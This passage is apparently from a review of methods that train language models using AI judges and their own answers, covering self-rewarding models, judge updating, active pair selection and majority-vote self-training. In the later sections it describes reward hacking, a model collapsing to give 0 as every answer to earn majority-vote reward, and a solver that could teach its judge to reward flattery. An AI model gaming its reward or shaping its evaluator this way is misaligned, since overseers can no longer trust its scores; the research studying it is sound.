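*EvoLM* (2026) keeps the judge's parameters fixed but trains a second model to write the scoring criteria for each question. That model earns reward when its criteria lead the judge to rank pairs of the chatbot's answers in the expected order. The standard the judge applies therefore changes, and someone who checked only whether the judge had been retrained would miss this.

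### Choosing which answers the judge compares

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) applies active learning with a fixed judge. Thirty language models answer each prompt, and the system picks two of the answers for labelling. Such data is meant to teach chatbots what people prefer, but in these experiments a large language model supplied the labels. It scored every answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following, and the answer with the higher average became the preferred one. Melikidze and colleagues say they used a model to make large comparisons affordable, not to replace human judgement altogether.

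They used the labelled pairs to train a chatbot and, separately, a reward model that predicts which answers are better. The table gives the improvement in percentage points for some of the selection methods.

| Pair that the method selects | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers at random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that both look good | 2.3 | 22.4 |
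| The largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| One answer from a small model and one from a large model, with no labelling | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Picking the most uncertain comparisons, the natural choice in active learning, worked worse for the chatbot than picking pairs at random. The two answers in an uncertain pair are often about equally good, so the chatbot learns little from the label about what to do differently. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with a large gap between the answers worked better than training on 60,000 random pairs. The researchers had scored all the answers in advance for this comparison, so the method would save labeling only if someone labeled just the selected pairs.

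Choosing pairs in this way is exploration, since the system changes neither the judge nor its criteria. But the system is exploring the judge's opinions, so it will pass on the judge's mistakes as efficiently as its correct judgments. The method that seeks the largest plausible gap raised the chatbot's score by 28 points on AlpacaEval 2, where another language model compares the answers, and by 4 points on school mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong.

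### Judges that change along with the model

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had one model both write answers and score them. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each a score out of five. Training made the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely, and the improved model did the scoring in the next round.

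The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. But the average length of its answers more than doubled, and automated judges are known to favour long answers, so its accuracy as a judge is better evidence. On human rankings it hadn't trained on, it ordered pairs of answers correctly 78.7% of the time before the loop began, 80.4% after the first round and 81.7% after the second. By this test, its standard moved slightly closer to human judgement. The study covered only this one run, and Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur in it.

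A judge that trains on its own scores may reinforce its biases. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) therefore update the judge with pairs of answers whose ranking they fix in advance. They assume the solver's answer is better than the proposer's, because only the solver has trained to answer questions. They also have the solver answer a task in parts, and assume the combined answer is better than one it writes all at once.

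They checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8, a model from outside the loop. It preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's in 88% of comparisons at first and about 66% later. It preferred the combined answer in only 21% of comparisons in the first round, and that share stayed below half until the fourth round before later reaching 70% to 80%. By this measure, about four in five of the early labels favoring the combined answer trained the judge to prefer the worse answer.

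The system improved anyway. Chu and colleagues compared it with a version whose judge stayed fixed.

| | Eleven tests with checkable answers | Three tests of open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Judge fixed | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Judge updated | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The two versions did about equally well for three rounds. Then the one with the fixed judge stopped improving, while the one with the updated judge kept improving through the tenth. The checkable tests were not part of the training loop, so updating the judge seems to have helped the solver improve, not merely score well. But most of the gain came without updating the judge (7.8 of the 9.5 points on the checkable tests and 6.8 of the 11.2 on the others). Updating mattered most for open-ended answers, which language models also score, so that part of the result is less certain.

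With this method, the solver can still shape its evaluator unintentionally, because half of the scheme treats whatever the solver writes as the better answer. If the solver habitually opens its replies with a compliment, those pairs can train the judge to treat compliments as a mark of quality. The judge's higher score on a separate test of reward models suggests that such habits didn't dominate in this case.

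### Can a model learn from its own unchecked answers?

A lender that labels rejected applicants with its own predictions learns nothing new about whether they would have repaid. A language model that trains on the majority vote among its own answers similarly gets no new information about which answers are correct, yet its test scores can rise. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), such training at first did about as well as training on the true answers, and at its peak roughly doubled the starting model's performance.

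Suppose a model faces 100 questions, each with two plausible answers. On 70 of them it gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the other 30 it gives the right answer 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 54%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. After enough training, the model is therefore always right on the 70 questions and always wrong on the 30, so its accuracy rises to 70%.

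The model has gained 16 points without any outside information, just by always giving the answer it was already most likely to give. But before training, its answers to the 30 questions varied, which was a sign that it might be wrong, and now it answers them with complete confidence. If the proportions had been reversed, with the likeliest answer right on only 30 questions, the same training would have lowered its accuracy from 46% to 30%.

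*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes this process as sharpening the model's initial distribution, and reports early success followed by collapse. Collapse can go further than in the example, because a model doesn't have to treat each question separately. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in some water, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about the top speed of a wheel. All its attempts agreed on 0, so it earned full reward both times.

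Agreement is therefore most useful when the model is already right more often than not, the questions have definite answers, and training stops early. Small training sets also prevented collapse in the sharpening study. Other safeguards ignore votes that are too uncertain, or step in when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says that these measures reduce the problem but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

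Some results are more favourable to self-judging. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model did nearly as well on four benchmarks when it judged its own answers as when much larger models judged them. A larger judge may add little if the small model can already recognise a good answer. But the comparison doesn't show what either kind of judge would miss in a longer run.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that self-play stalls unless the amount a model can learn from its data keeps growing, and that systems should therefore actively seek information. Even a little outside information can help. The experiments on majority voting avoided collapse by using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues used another company's model, Claude 2, to compare saved versions of their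 own model during training. Chu and colleagues, who describe their method as needing no data, started from a judge that others had trained on preferences, and ended each run when its benchmark scores began to fall.
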